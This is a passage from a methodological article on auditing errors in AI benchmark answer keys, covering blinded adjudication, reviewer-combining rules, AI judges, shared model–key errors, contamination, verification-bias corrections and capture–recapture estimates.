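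2. The adjudicator sees the model's answer and the recorded answer in random order and the same format, without knowing which is which, and judges each one separately.
3. If the case is still undecided, the adjudicator reads the arguments for both answers.

Recording a verdict at every stage shows how often the arguments change reviewers' minds. For programming tasks, the reviewer can judge the code against the task description before learning which tests it failed.

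Solving a question from scratch takes much longer than checking a solution, and on research-level questions even a good expert may fail to find an answer that they would recognise as correct if they saw it. Stopping after the first stage would therefore lower the adjudicators' sensitivity. But an expert who sees only the model's derivation may overlook a mistake that an independent attempt would have exposed.

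If the list contains only disagreements, even blinded adjudicators know that every key on it is disputed, and they may go looking for faults. An auditor can hide which keys are disputed by mixing in *control items*, whose correct answers are already established. The auditor can also use these items to estimate the error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The auditor needs some controls that are known genuine failures and some that are known false failures. To make a genuine failure, the auditor can pair a carefully verified key with a wrong answer that a model really gave. To make a false failure, the auditor can take an item that the model answered correctly and replace the answer in the key with a plausible wrong one. The controls should look like the other items and be about as hard, because adjudicators who catch every key error on easy controls may still do badly on specialised questions,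 and the formula would then correct for too little error.

### Two reviewers and an "ambiguous" verdict

Two adjudicators who work independently can catch each other's mistakes, but the result depends heavily on how the auditor combines their verdicts. The table assumes a true false-failure share of 26.9% and adjudicators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes:

| An output counts as correct if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share |
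|---|---|---|---|
| One adjudicator accepts it | 90% | 90% | 31.5% |
| Both of two accept it | 81% | 99% | 22.5% |
| Either of two accepts it | 99% | 81% | 40.5% |
| At least two of three accept it | 97.2% | 97.2% | 28.2% |

The same people reviewing the same outputs would report anything from 22.5% to 40.5%, depending on the rule used to decide each item. An audit report that says "two experts reviewed each item" without stating that rule doesn't give readers enough information to interpret its figure.

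The majority rule comes closest to the truth and needs only slightly more reviews than double review. Two such adjudicators would disagree on 18% of the items, and only those need a third verdict, since a third person can't outvote two who agree. This averages 2.18 reviews per item. These results assume that adjudicators make mistakes independently. If they all learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on the wrong verdict however many there are. A third adjudicator who reads the other two's arguments first isn't independent either.

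High agreement between adjudicators is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, but low agreement is more informative. If two equally good adjudicators with independent mistakes disagree on 30% of the items, each is wrong on about 18% of them.

Some disagreements have no clear verdict, and forcing adjudicators to choose hides this. The FDA advises against discarding equivocal test results and suggests one calculation that counts them all as positive and another that counts them all as negative. Suppose that in the running example, the adjudicators still find 42 and 9 false failures, but call another six of the 60 confident disagreements and 12 of the 60 others undecided:

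| Treatment of undecided items | Estimated false-failure share |
|---|---|
| All genuine failures | 31.5% |
| Left out | 36.5% |
| Half of them false failures | 40.0% |
| All false failures | 48.5% |

Leaving out the undecided items assumes that, in each group, they would split like the decided ones. That is doubtful, because the undecided items differ from the others in ways that kept them from being decided. The range from 31.5% to 48.5% is wider than the confidence interval for sampling error, so a larger sample would help less than better experts would.

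*Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* recommends recording adjudicators' uncertainty, either as a third outcome or as a probability. If an adjudicator thinks an output is 60% likely to be correct, the auditor can create ten copies of the dataset, mark the output as correct in about six of them and combine the results. This uses more of what the adjudicator knows than a forced choice does, but only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate.

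The verdict form should have separate options for "the question has no single answer" and "I can't tell", because a specialist may be able to settle a case that the reviewer can't, but consulting more experts won't fix a flaw in the question itself.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

A 2025 disagreement about Humanity's Last Exam shows how much these choices matter. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its system on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and found some of the recorded answers puzzling. It then had experts evaluate the answers and their rationales using its research tools. It estimated that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicts the recorded answers to 29% of the text-only questions in these fields, plus or minus 3.7 points.

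The exam's developers responded by reviewing a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. They said the rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach.

The rule for combining reviewers therefore accounts for about seven points of the 11-point gap between the estimates. The remaining four points are only slightly more than FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two reviews also covered different questions. There is little reason to think the experts on the two sides judged the science very differently.

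The two groups also counted different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicting evidence in the literature, while the exam's team counted disagreement between experts. A key can be right even if one paper contradicts it, and experts can disagree about a question that no paper addresses.

One question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. By FutureHouse's reading of the US pharmacopeia, that limit applies to vials, while the contents of ampoules should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed, so this looks like an ordinary error in the key.

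Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas and doesn't count as terrestrial matter in the literature. A reviewer might accept the answer if it only had to be defensible, but probably wouldn't under the exam's own standard, which required a single objectively correct answer.

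A high error rate in this exam isn't surprising, because its builders kept only questions that models failed, and Guo's screening results showed that such filtering collects wrong keys. The original reviewers also didn't have to fully verify a rationale that would take more than five minutes to check. Between a fifth and a third of the biology and chemistry keys were probably open to serious objection, but neither figure is a false-failure share.

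### AI judges as adjudicators

An AI judge can assess the same item with and without the model's answer in view, but the auditor needs to know how often it is wrong on the items in question. Guo tested two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both said so. The table shows their recall:

| Images | Standard of comparison | Share with a wrong label | Recall |
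|---|---|---|---|
| 486 ImageNet images that classifiers failed | Human relabelling | 50% | 0.68 |
| 292 random ImageNet images | Human relabelling | 11% | 0.47 |
| 301 ImageNet-Hard images from ImageNet | Human relabelling | 32% | 0.40 |
| 143 ImageNet-Hard images from other sources | One annotator | 41% | 0.65 |
| 140 ImageNet-A images | One annotator | 10% | 0.07 |

Guo had set minimum standards for the judges of 0.50 recall and 0.80 precision. The judges met both on the images that classifiers failed, with a precision of 0.86. An older human relabelling of the same images had higher recall (0.81) but lower precision (0.68), so by this test the judges were a reasonable substitute for people. But on ImageNet-A, the judges found one of the 14 wrong labels.

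The recall of 0.07 is based on only 14 errors, as judged by one person. But the Wilson interval for one in 14 runs from 1% to 31%, so chance alone can't explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.68. People had already checked ImageNet-A by hand, so the remaining errors may be the subtle ones. Requiring both judges to agree also lowers recall. In a larger sample of ImageNet-A images, at least one judge flagged 15.8%, while both flagged 4.0%.

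Anchoring seems to explain little of this. When Guo hid the answer options that other models had suggested, the judges' precision and recall on the ImageNet images hardly changed. Judges that read a persuasive written solution might be more susceptible to anchoring than judges that look at a picture and a list of class names.

Correcting for the judges' error rates made the ImageNet-A estimate worse because the rates came from different images. Guo used rates measured on four sets of ImageNet images, which lowered the estimate from 4.0% to between 0% and 3%, further from the annotator's figure of 10%. On the images that classifiers got wrong, for example, the judges had wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct labels, a rate derived from Guo's other figures. At that rate, false alarms alone would have produced more flags than the judges raised on ImageNet-A, so the corrected estimate is 0%.

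As in prediction-powered inference, the auditor should therefore check an AI judge against human verdicts, preferably blinded, on a random sample of the same disagreements. The sample needs enough false failures to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which can take many reviews if false failures are rare. Good results on last year's benchmark, or on an easier part of this one, aren't a substitute for this check.

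The estimate also depends on the choice of judge. The FDA says that repeating a new test on the discrepant specimens provides no useful information about the test's performance, and asking a model to judge its own disputed answers is much the same. A judge that repeated all of the model's mistakes would accept all 500 disagreements in the running example and give the model a perfect score. A judge from another developer is a better choice, but it may have learned many of the same mistakes.

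## Why models and answer keys share the same errors

Shared errors are *false passes*, wrong outputs that the program marks as correct. Some causes of shared errors become rarer as models improve, while others become more common.

### The same source or convention

A model and the person who wrote the answer key may have learned the same wrong thing. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three lexicographers rechecked part of a benchmark in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. One sentence mentions a 180-page "negotiation text". The sense of "negotiation" recorded in the key was a discussion intended to produce an agreement, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 all chose it too. The lexicographers, working independently, all chose a different sense, the activity or business of negotiating. The annotator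 and the three models probably chose the recorded sense because it is plausible and close to the other one.

A review of those models' disagreements with the key would have missed this item. The lexicographers saw it because the study selected items on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the key. So the same model can match a wrong key in one set-up and contradict it in most others.

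Sometimes a model and an answer key share an error because both draw on the same published text. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?*, most of the wrong keys in MMLU's formal logic questions come from a publisher's website. One key accepts the formula (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, although the two are equivalent. A model trained on the website could repeat such errors without having been trained on MMLU. Models and keys can also share unstated assumptions. MMLU's law questions are often based on US law without stating it. A model that also assumes US law will match the key, so reviewing disagreements won't reveal the flaw in the question.

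### Models that have seen the benchmark

A model's training data may also have included the recorded answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. OpenAI first noticed signs of it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software project had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

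OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. The models had clearly seen some of the material, but this doesn't prove that memory explains all 31 solutions.

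Those solutions also make the benchmark look less defective than it is. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 that OpenAI's audit found defective, a review of GPT-5.2's failures could find at most 51 of the 82. The benchmark's minimum defect rate would then fall from 16.4% to 10.2%, even though the tests had not changed.

The effect on a multiple-choice benchmark is worse, because there the memorised answer is itself wrong. In the earlier invented case, 200 of 5,000 keys were wrong, and each model matched 40 of them and had 640 marked failures. Suppose again that a model is right whenever it contradicts a wrong key. If it now memorises the recorded answers to 100 of the questions with wrong keys, and nothing else changes, the results are:

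| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys in the benchmark | 200 | 200 |
| Marked failures | 640 | 540 |
| Wrong keys that a full review of them finds | 160 | 60 |
| False-failure share | 25% | 11% |
| Shared errors | 40 | 140 |
| Recorded accuracy | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy after a full review of disagreements | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| True accuracy | 89.6% | 87.6% |

The model's true accuracy falls by two points while its recorded accuracy rises by two. The reviewed score stays the same because each memorised wrong answer adds one pass and removes one false failure.

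Software tests are a partial exception. A patch that includes `edit_only` may work, so it can deserve to pass even though the model needed inside knowledge to write it. In that case, contamination hides a defective test but doesn't create a false pass.

Memorised answer keys are hard to detect. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found that, in MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, models matched the key on defective questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. A model working from knowledge alone should match the key less often on defective questions, so the paper suggests memorisation as the cause. But the same pattern could arise if the models and the key share an assumption about US law or rely on the same faulty website.

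In another test, Philippov and colleagues reasoned that a model which had memorised the old labels would lose points when the lexicographers corrected them. On the 211 items with changed labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost five, so it had shared only five of these errors with the old key. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because an item could enter the review only if most GPT-5.5 variants disputed its label, which excluded nearly every wrong label that GPT-5.5 had memorised. Nobody reviewed the other 4,554 labels.

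### Keys that a related model wrote or checked

Some benchmark builders use a language model to write the reference answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how this affects scores by treating one model's answers to MMLU questions as the key and scoring other models against them. Models less accurate than the key-writing model scored too high, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for being right where the key-writing model was wrong.

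In an invented example, a model writes the answer key for 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. On those 100 questions, a weaker model from the same company gets credit for repeating 60 of the wrong answers and is marked wrong on 20 correct ones, so its score is four points too high. A stronger model from another company gets credit for repeating 15 and is marked wrong on 75 correct answers, so its score is six points too low. Reviewing the weaker model's disagreements with the key would uncover 40 of the 100 errors, and reviewing the stronger model's would uncover 85.

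If people check a human-written key by reviewing only the labels that differ from models' answers, the errors that the models share with the key will survive. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections favour language models because a label could change only where their panel had objected to it. After such a repair, the benchmark has fewer wrong labels, but a larger proportion of those left are shared errors. A second review of disagreements with similar models will find little, and readers could easily mistake that for evidence that the key is now correct.

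### Lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question picks any given option a quarter of the time, including a wrong option recorded as the answer. With K wrong keys and a model that guesses on a share g of the questions, the expected number of shared errors from guessing is

K × g / 4

If 200 four-option questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that guesses on every question would match about 50 of those wrong answers. A model that guesses on a tenth of the questions would match about five. That second model would match about two if each question had ten options, and almost none if the answers were free text.

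Adding models removes most of the matches caused by guessing. Three models guessing independently would all match a wrong key only one time in 64, or on about three of the 200 questions. Mistakes with a common cause are much harder to remove this way.

### How alike models' mistakes are

If models made mistakes independently, two models that both missed a four-option question would pick the same wrong option about a third of the time. In Kim and colleagues' data on 71 models, such pairs did so 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

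*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the October 2026 audit of MMStar, found an even greater overlap of 64% to 74%, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The audit used two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B, and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano.

These figures overstate the overlap somewhat, because "wrong" here means different from the key. When the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they count as making the same mistake. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 100 questions, but both are right on 40 of them because the key is wrong. If they agree on a third of the other 60, as they would by chance, the measured overlap is 60%. The overstatement is greatest for accurate models, since wrong keys make up more of their marked failures. Wrong keys can't explain all of the overlap, though. One pair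 in Kim and colleagues' data gave the same wrong answer on about 22% of all MMLU questions, while *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that only 6.5% of the questions are defective.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An auditor therefore can't use developers' names to judge how similar two models are. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures.

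Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often models fail on the same questions. The average correlation between failures was 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different developers. Liu also gives a formula for the chance that every model in a group fails, which an auditor can adapt to shared errors. If each of M models matches a wrong key with probability m, and the correlation between them is ρ, the share of wrong keys that all of them match is

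product over j = 0, …, M − 1 of (mk + j) / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

The table applies this to 200 wrong keys, 40 of which each model matches. It shows how many remain hidden from a review of every item on which any model disagrees with the key:

| Models | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Different developers (ρ = 0.47) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Same family (ρ = 0.52) | 40 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
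| One model, run repeatedly (ρ = 0.68) | 40 | 30 | 25 | 22 |

A second model is useful, but the fourth exposes only about three or four more errors, whether or not it comes from a new developer. The table is only an illustration, because Liu measured failures in general, and models may overlap more or less than that in matching wrong keys. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a few extra models will uncover nearly all the shared errors, as the extra models did in the independent case.

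An auditor could compare models in pairs to find ones that add information. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures, among all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Two models with a low share are a better combination for an audit than two with a high share.

### When every model contradicts the key

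When models make similar mistakes, their shared disagreement with the key is also weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical system that draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. On the MedQA exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) differed from the key. The share was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions.

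Wang and colleagues treat all of these answers as wrong, though some keys may be at fault. They also showed the model documents that supported other answers. Depending on the benchmark, it then abandoned 14% to 27% of the unanimous answers that differed from the key, but only 3% to 6% of those that matched it. Showing the model counter-evidence gives some information that repeating the question doesn't. But the model kept most of the answers marked wrong, so an auditor can't treat its persistence as proof that it is right.

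Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Liu examined six of the 198 questions in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. These were the questions on which models from four developers gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. On two of them, the models were right and the program rejected the format of their answer. Liu attributes the other four to conventions that the models share. On a physics question, for example, all four models made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions, while the key has 3,536.

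One of those four may be a false failure after all. The models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, and the key has 11.44 kJ per gram. Liu describes these as the same quantity in different units, so an adjudicator might accept the models' answer unless the question specified the unit.

Someone has to check the disputed labels, because changing them all to match the model would have turned some correct labels into new shared errors. Of the 363 items on which at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed the label, the lexicographers changed 211 labels (58%), upheld 96 (26%) and removed 56 items (15%). They removed an item if at least two of them found that they couldn't answer it, or if all three chose different senses.

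### Whether better models make the problem vanish

A model that was always right would share no errors with the answer key. It would contradict the key wherever the key was wrong, and every answer marked wrong would actually be correct. Reviewing those answers would reveal the whole key-error rate, once the auditor had set aside the grader's mistakes. Shared errors might therefore disappear as models improve, if better models are less likely to repeat the key's mistakes.

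A model that has memorised the key is the opposite case. It never disagrees with the key, so there is nothing to review. With 200 wrong keys among 5,000, the two compare as follows:

| | Always right | Has memorised the key |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded accuracy | 96% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 96% |
| False failures | 200 | 0 |
| False passes | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong keys that a review of disagreements finds | 200 | 0 |

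When an answer key contains errors, a model that has memorised the key scores higher than one that answers every question correctly. Real models fall between these two, and a new model may be both more capable and more familiar with the benchmark than its predecessor. If it disagrees with the key less often, it may be making fewer mistakes of its own or repeating more of the key's errors.

Models can pick up an annotator's habits even without seeing the test labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels their crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large classifier, best matched the original wrong labels but ranked 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation they offer is that larger models learn the systematic errors in the training labels more closely.

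The reversal is probably smaller than these ranks suggest. A classifier that matches the wrong label on an image can't also match the corrected one, so some reversal is automatic. A detector based on ResNet-50 proposed the corrected labels, and this favours classifiers that resemble ResNet-50, which itself came second. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. The result still shows that a higher score on the original labels can come partly from reproducing their errors.

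### How false passes offset false failures

False passes and false failures cancel out in the recorded score, so a benchmark with 100 of each would report the right accuracy while marking 200 outputs incorrectly. Reviewing disagreements removes this offset because it corrects only the false failures.

The amount by which false passes offset false failures also differs from model to model, so an auditor can't rely on it when comparing models. A model related to the one that wrote the key will have more false passes and fewer false failures than an equally accurate unrelated model. The errors don't offset each other at all when developers use the marks as rewards in training, because a false pass rewards a wrong answer and a false failure penalises a right one.

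## Adding a sample of the agreements

An auditor can estimate the number of shared errors by reviewing some of the answers that match the key. In the running example, the 4,500 agreements become a third stratum, alongside the high-confidence and low-confidence disagreements. The auditor samples them at random at a known rate and weights the results as before. Every item then has a known chance of review, so the key-error rate and the corrected accuracy no longer depend on an assumption about unreviewed items.

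Adjudicators who know that an item is an agreement will expect the key to be correct and may check it less carefully. Mixing agreements and disagreements in one list doesn't hide which is which if each disagreement comes with two answers and each agreement with only one. The auditor can add a second answer to each agreement, preferably a wrong one that another model gave. Alternatively, the adjudicators can judge the key's answer alone on every item, and see the model's answer to a disagreement only afterwards.

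### The running example with 300 agreements

The key-error rate also includes disagreements on which the key and the model are both wrong. Suppose the adjudicators found three of these among the 60 reviewed items in each disagreement stratum, and that every false failure came from a wrong key. They then review 300 agreements and find three shared errors:

| Stratum | Items | Reviewed | Wrong keys found | Each counts as | Estimated wrong keys |
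|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence disagreements | 150 | 60 | 45 | 2.5 | 112.5 |
| Low-confidence disagreements | 350 | 60 | 12 | 5.83 | 70 |
| Agreements | 4,500 | 300 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 5,000 | 420 | 60 | | 227.5 |

The estimated key-error rate is 227.5 / 5,000, or about 4.6%. The disagreements alone would have given an estimate of 182.5 wrong keys, or a minimum error rate of 3.65%. The capture share of the model's disagreements is therefore 182.5 / 227.5, or about 80%.

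The estimate of 45 shared errors is rough because it is based on only three found in a sample of 300. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that proportion runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 9 to 130 shared errors. Combining the Wilson limits of the three strata gives a key-error rate between 3.6% and 6.5%.

The corrected accuracy falls from 93.15% to 92.25%, with an interval of about 90.4% to 93.2%. The whole interval is just above the recorded accuracy of 90%, so the auditor now has evidence that the benchmark understates the model's accuracy. A sample of 60 agreements with no errors wouldn't have been enough, because shared errors could still make up as much as 5% of the agreements. That upper limit is 225 shared errors, which is more than the estimated number of false failures.

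When wrong keys are this rare, false alarms can greatly distort the estimate. An adjudicator who wrongly rejects 1% of correct keys would report about three errors in 300 agreements even if there were none. Independent experts should therefore check every reported shared error, if possible against the question's original source. This takes little work when there are only a handful of reports.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

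In medical research, *verification bias* is the distortion that arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer among men below it. In a benchmark audit, a wrong key corresponds to the disease, a disagreement between the model and the key to a positive test, and adjudication to the biopsy.

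*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only people with positive results get the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low. Here the sensitivity is the capture share. It would appear to be 100% in a review of disagreements alone, because every wrong key the reviewers found would be a disagreement.

Adding some agreements without weighting them leaves much of the bias. In the running example, 57 of the 60 wrong keys found were disagreements, so the capture share would appear to be 95% instead of 80%. Specificity, the share of sound keys that the model matches, would appear to be 82.5% instead of 93.3%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* calls this unweighted approach "complete case analysis".

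The *Begg–Greenes correction* groups patients by test result. In each group, it takes the share of examined patients who have the disease and applies that share to the patients nobody examined. In the running example, 1% of the reviewed agreements had wrong keys, so the correction estimates that 42 of the 4,200 unreviewed ones do too. Adding the three already found gives 45, the same as the weighted estimate.

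The two methods reach this figure from different assumptions. Weighting assumes the auditor knows each item's chance of selection, while Begg–Greenes assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those examined are as likely to have the disease as those not examined. A doctor who orders biopsies for men with low PSA levels and a family history of cancer breaks the second assumption, unless the correction also groups patients by family history. A benchmark auditor can make both assumptions true by drawing the agreements at random. Both methods also need some examined cases in every group, and the definitive examination must be correct.

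Begg–Greenes also works with several tests at once, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies it to three. An auditor with three models could sort the items into eight groups by which models match the key. Each nonempty group would need some reviews, including the largest, where all three models match.

No correction can make up for having too few shared errors in the sample. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which such methods performed poorly when there were few false negatives, which correspond to shared errors here. In the running example, finding two shared errors instead of three would lower the estimate from 45 to 30, and finding four would raise it to 60.

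Checking positive results with a better reference test than negative ones causes another bias, making both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the definitive test for a blood clot in the lung. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. An auditor would run the same risk by sending disagreements to experts and agreements to a cheap AI reviewer, which may well make the same mistakes as the model.

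### Dividing the reviews

Neyman allocation divides the reviews among the strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation. For the key-error rate, this product is 65 for the high-confidence disagreements, 140 for the low-confidence ones and 448 for the agreements. The agreements should therefore get about 69% of the reviews. Only 1% of them have wrong keys, but they make up nine-tenths of the benchmark. The best allocation for corrected accuracy is almost the same.

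For the false-failure share, the agreements should get no reviews at all. The table compares the two allocations for 420 reviews:

| Best allocation for | High confidence | Low confidence | Agreements | Standard error of the false-failure share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-error rate | 42 | 90 | 288 | 2.9 |
| False-failure share | 149 | 271 | 0 | 0.7 |

An auditor therefore has to decide which rate matters most before dividing the reviews. The example's split of 60, 60 and 300 is close to the best one for estimating the key-error rate, and gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the whole benchmark would need about 940 reviews to be as precise.

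The best allocation of reviews depends on how common shared errors are among the agreements, which the auditor has to guess. The agreements should get about 41% of the reviews if 0.1% of them are shared errors, and about 79% if 3% are.

Dividing the agreements into strata can make the sample more informative. Suppose a second model disagrees with the key on 500 of the 4,500 agreements, and those 500 contain 30 of the 45 shared errors. Reviewing 300 agreements, 98 from the 500 and 202 from the other 4,000, would be as precise as reviewing about 450 drawn without strata.

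The model's confidence may be a poor guide to which agreements to review. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* explains that the wrong labels in that document collection are frequent and follow consistent patterns, so a classifier trained on them learns the wrong convention and applies it with high confidence. An auditor who reviewed only low-confidence agreements would miss these errors, whereas a random sample would include them in proportion to their number.

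### The medical audit that included 60 agreements

The audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* included a small random sample of agreements with the answer key. Its AI auditor judged the answer keys for 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed with each other, 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 chosen at random from the 1,448 that all twelve solved.

The researchers shuffled the three groups together, and the auditor chose its own answer before rating each key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood.

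Reviewers objected to none of the 60 sampled questions that every model solved, even in the first round. By the rule of three, at most about 5% of the 1,448 such questions are defective, or roughly 70. That is more than the 65 defective questions the audit found among those every model missed, so we can't conclude from this sample that most of the defects are in the questions models fail.

The limit also assumes that the auditor would detect every defect. In Guo's tests, two AI judges detected only 47% of the wrong labels in a random set of ImageNet images. With that sensitivity, the upper limit would be about 10%, or 150 questions. The true sensitivity may be even lower on questions where twelve other models agreed with the key. If the auditor had learned all the same mistakes as those models, it would flag none of them, and its 60 reviews would provide no information about shared errors.

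The three groups, of 445, 107 and 1,448 questions, also leave out 1,076 of the benchmark's 3,076 questions (35%), which had no chance of review. On these, the four leading models didn't disagree with each other, but at least one of the twelve models matched the key and at least one didn't. On many of them, a weaker model probably made a mistake. But the group would also include any question on which all four leading models gave the same answer against the key while a weaker model matched it, which would be a reason to suspect the key.

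If all 1,076 missing items were sound, the 125 upheld objections would give a defect rate of 4.1%. If all 1,076 were defective and the 1,448 contained another 70 defects, the rate would be 41%. If a random sample of 60 of the missing items had produced no objections, this maximum would have fallen to about 8%, again assuming that the auditor misses nothing.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, had human experts do a similar check on a benchmark of 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions. The experts reviewed 20 questions on which every model matched the key and the 20 on which models matched it least often, without knowing which were which. They flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal. At least one of these came from the first group, since the second had only 20. But Ye and colleagues chose the first group by ID number instead of at random, so the result can't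 be scaled up to the rest of the benchmark. A flag for revision also doesn't necessarily mean that the key was wrong.

### Random samples of the whole benchmark

An auditor who only wants the key-error rate can ignore the models' answers and review a random sample of all the items. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts annotated MMLU-Redux by reviewing 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. They looked for unclear questions or options, wrong keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one.

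More than 9% of the 5,700 reviewed questions had an error, but the estimate for all of MMLU is 6.49% because it weights each subject by its size. The error rate varies widely between subjects, reaching 57% in virology.

The result depends partly on the reviewers. Three annotators reviewed five of the subjects with many errors, and the researchers measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether a question had an error at all ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

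The 5.5% defect rate that Harris and colleagues estimated for the British public health benchmark also comes from a random sample of the whole set. Pairs of experts reviewed the first 150 of the 800 sampled questions, and all the reviewers settled the differences together. A single expert then reviewed each of the other 650. In an earlier trial with 150 questions, two experts had agreed on 81%, with a kappa of only 0.39. The published interval of 4.1% to 7.3% does not account for such disagreements between experts.

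The same study shows how much a review of one model's disagreements can miss. Harris and colleagues tested models on 760 of the reviewed questions, and their percentages imply that 42 of these were invalid. GPT-4.1 matched the key on 33 of the 42, so reviewing only its disagreements with the key would have found nine invalid questions, for a minimum defect rate of 1.2%.

Gemma-3-1B, a much weaker model, matched the key on only 11 of the invalid questions. Reviewing its failures would have found the other 31, but reviewers would have had to read more than half of the benchmark. Most of the invalid questions had a second good option, so an answer that matched the key was usually defensible and not an error shared with the key.

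*SALUS* uses an AI auditor and corrects it with a random human sample. This worked for database queries partly because errors were so common. At an error rate of 37%, a sample of 200 tasks contains about 74 flawed ones, enough to measure how many the AI auditor catches. In the running example, 200 random items would contain about nine wrong keys, and only two of those would be shared errors.

### Capture–recapture

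*Capture–recapture* estimates how many errors remain undetected from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the population. For two detectors of key errors, the estimate is

total errors = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

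This formula gives the total of about 158 wrong keys from Yue and Vance's MMLU figures. The models found 63 errors, the experts found 85, and both found 34 of the same ones, so the total is 63 × 85 / 34. Together they found 114 different errors, which would leave about 44 undetected. The Wilson interval for 34 of 85 is 30% to 51%, which gives a total between about 125 and 208. These figures count only wrong keys, while the 6.49% estimate for MMLU also includes unclear questions and other defects.

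The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an error found by one is no more likely than any other error to be found by the other. Some errors are easier for everyone to notice, which breaks this assumption. Suppose a benchmark has 100 blatant errors and 100 subtle ones, and each detector finds 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones:

| Errors | Actual number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
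|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

The estimate is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, although there are 200 errors. It is too low because both detectors found mostly blatant errors, which increased their overlap. The estimate is still closer to the true total than 132, the number of different errors the detectors found.

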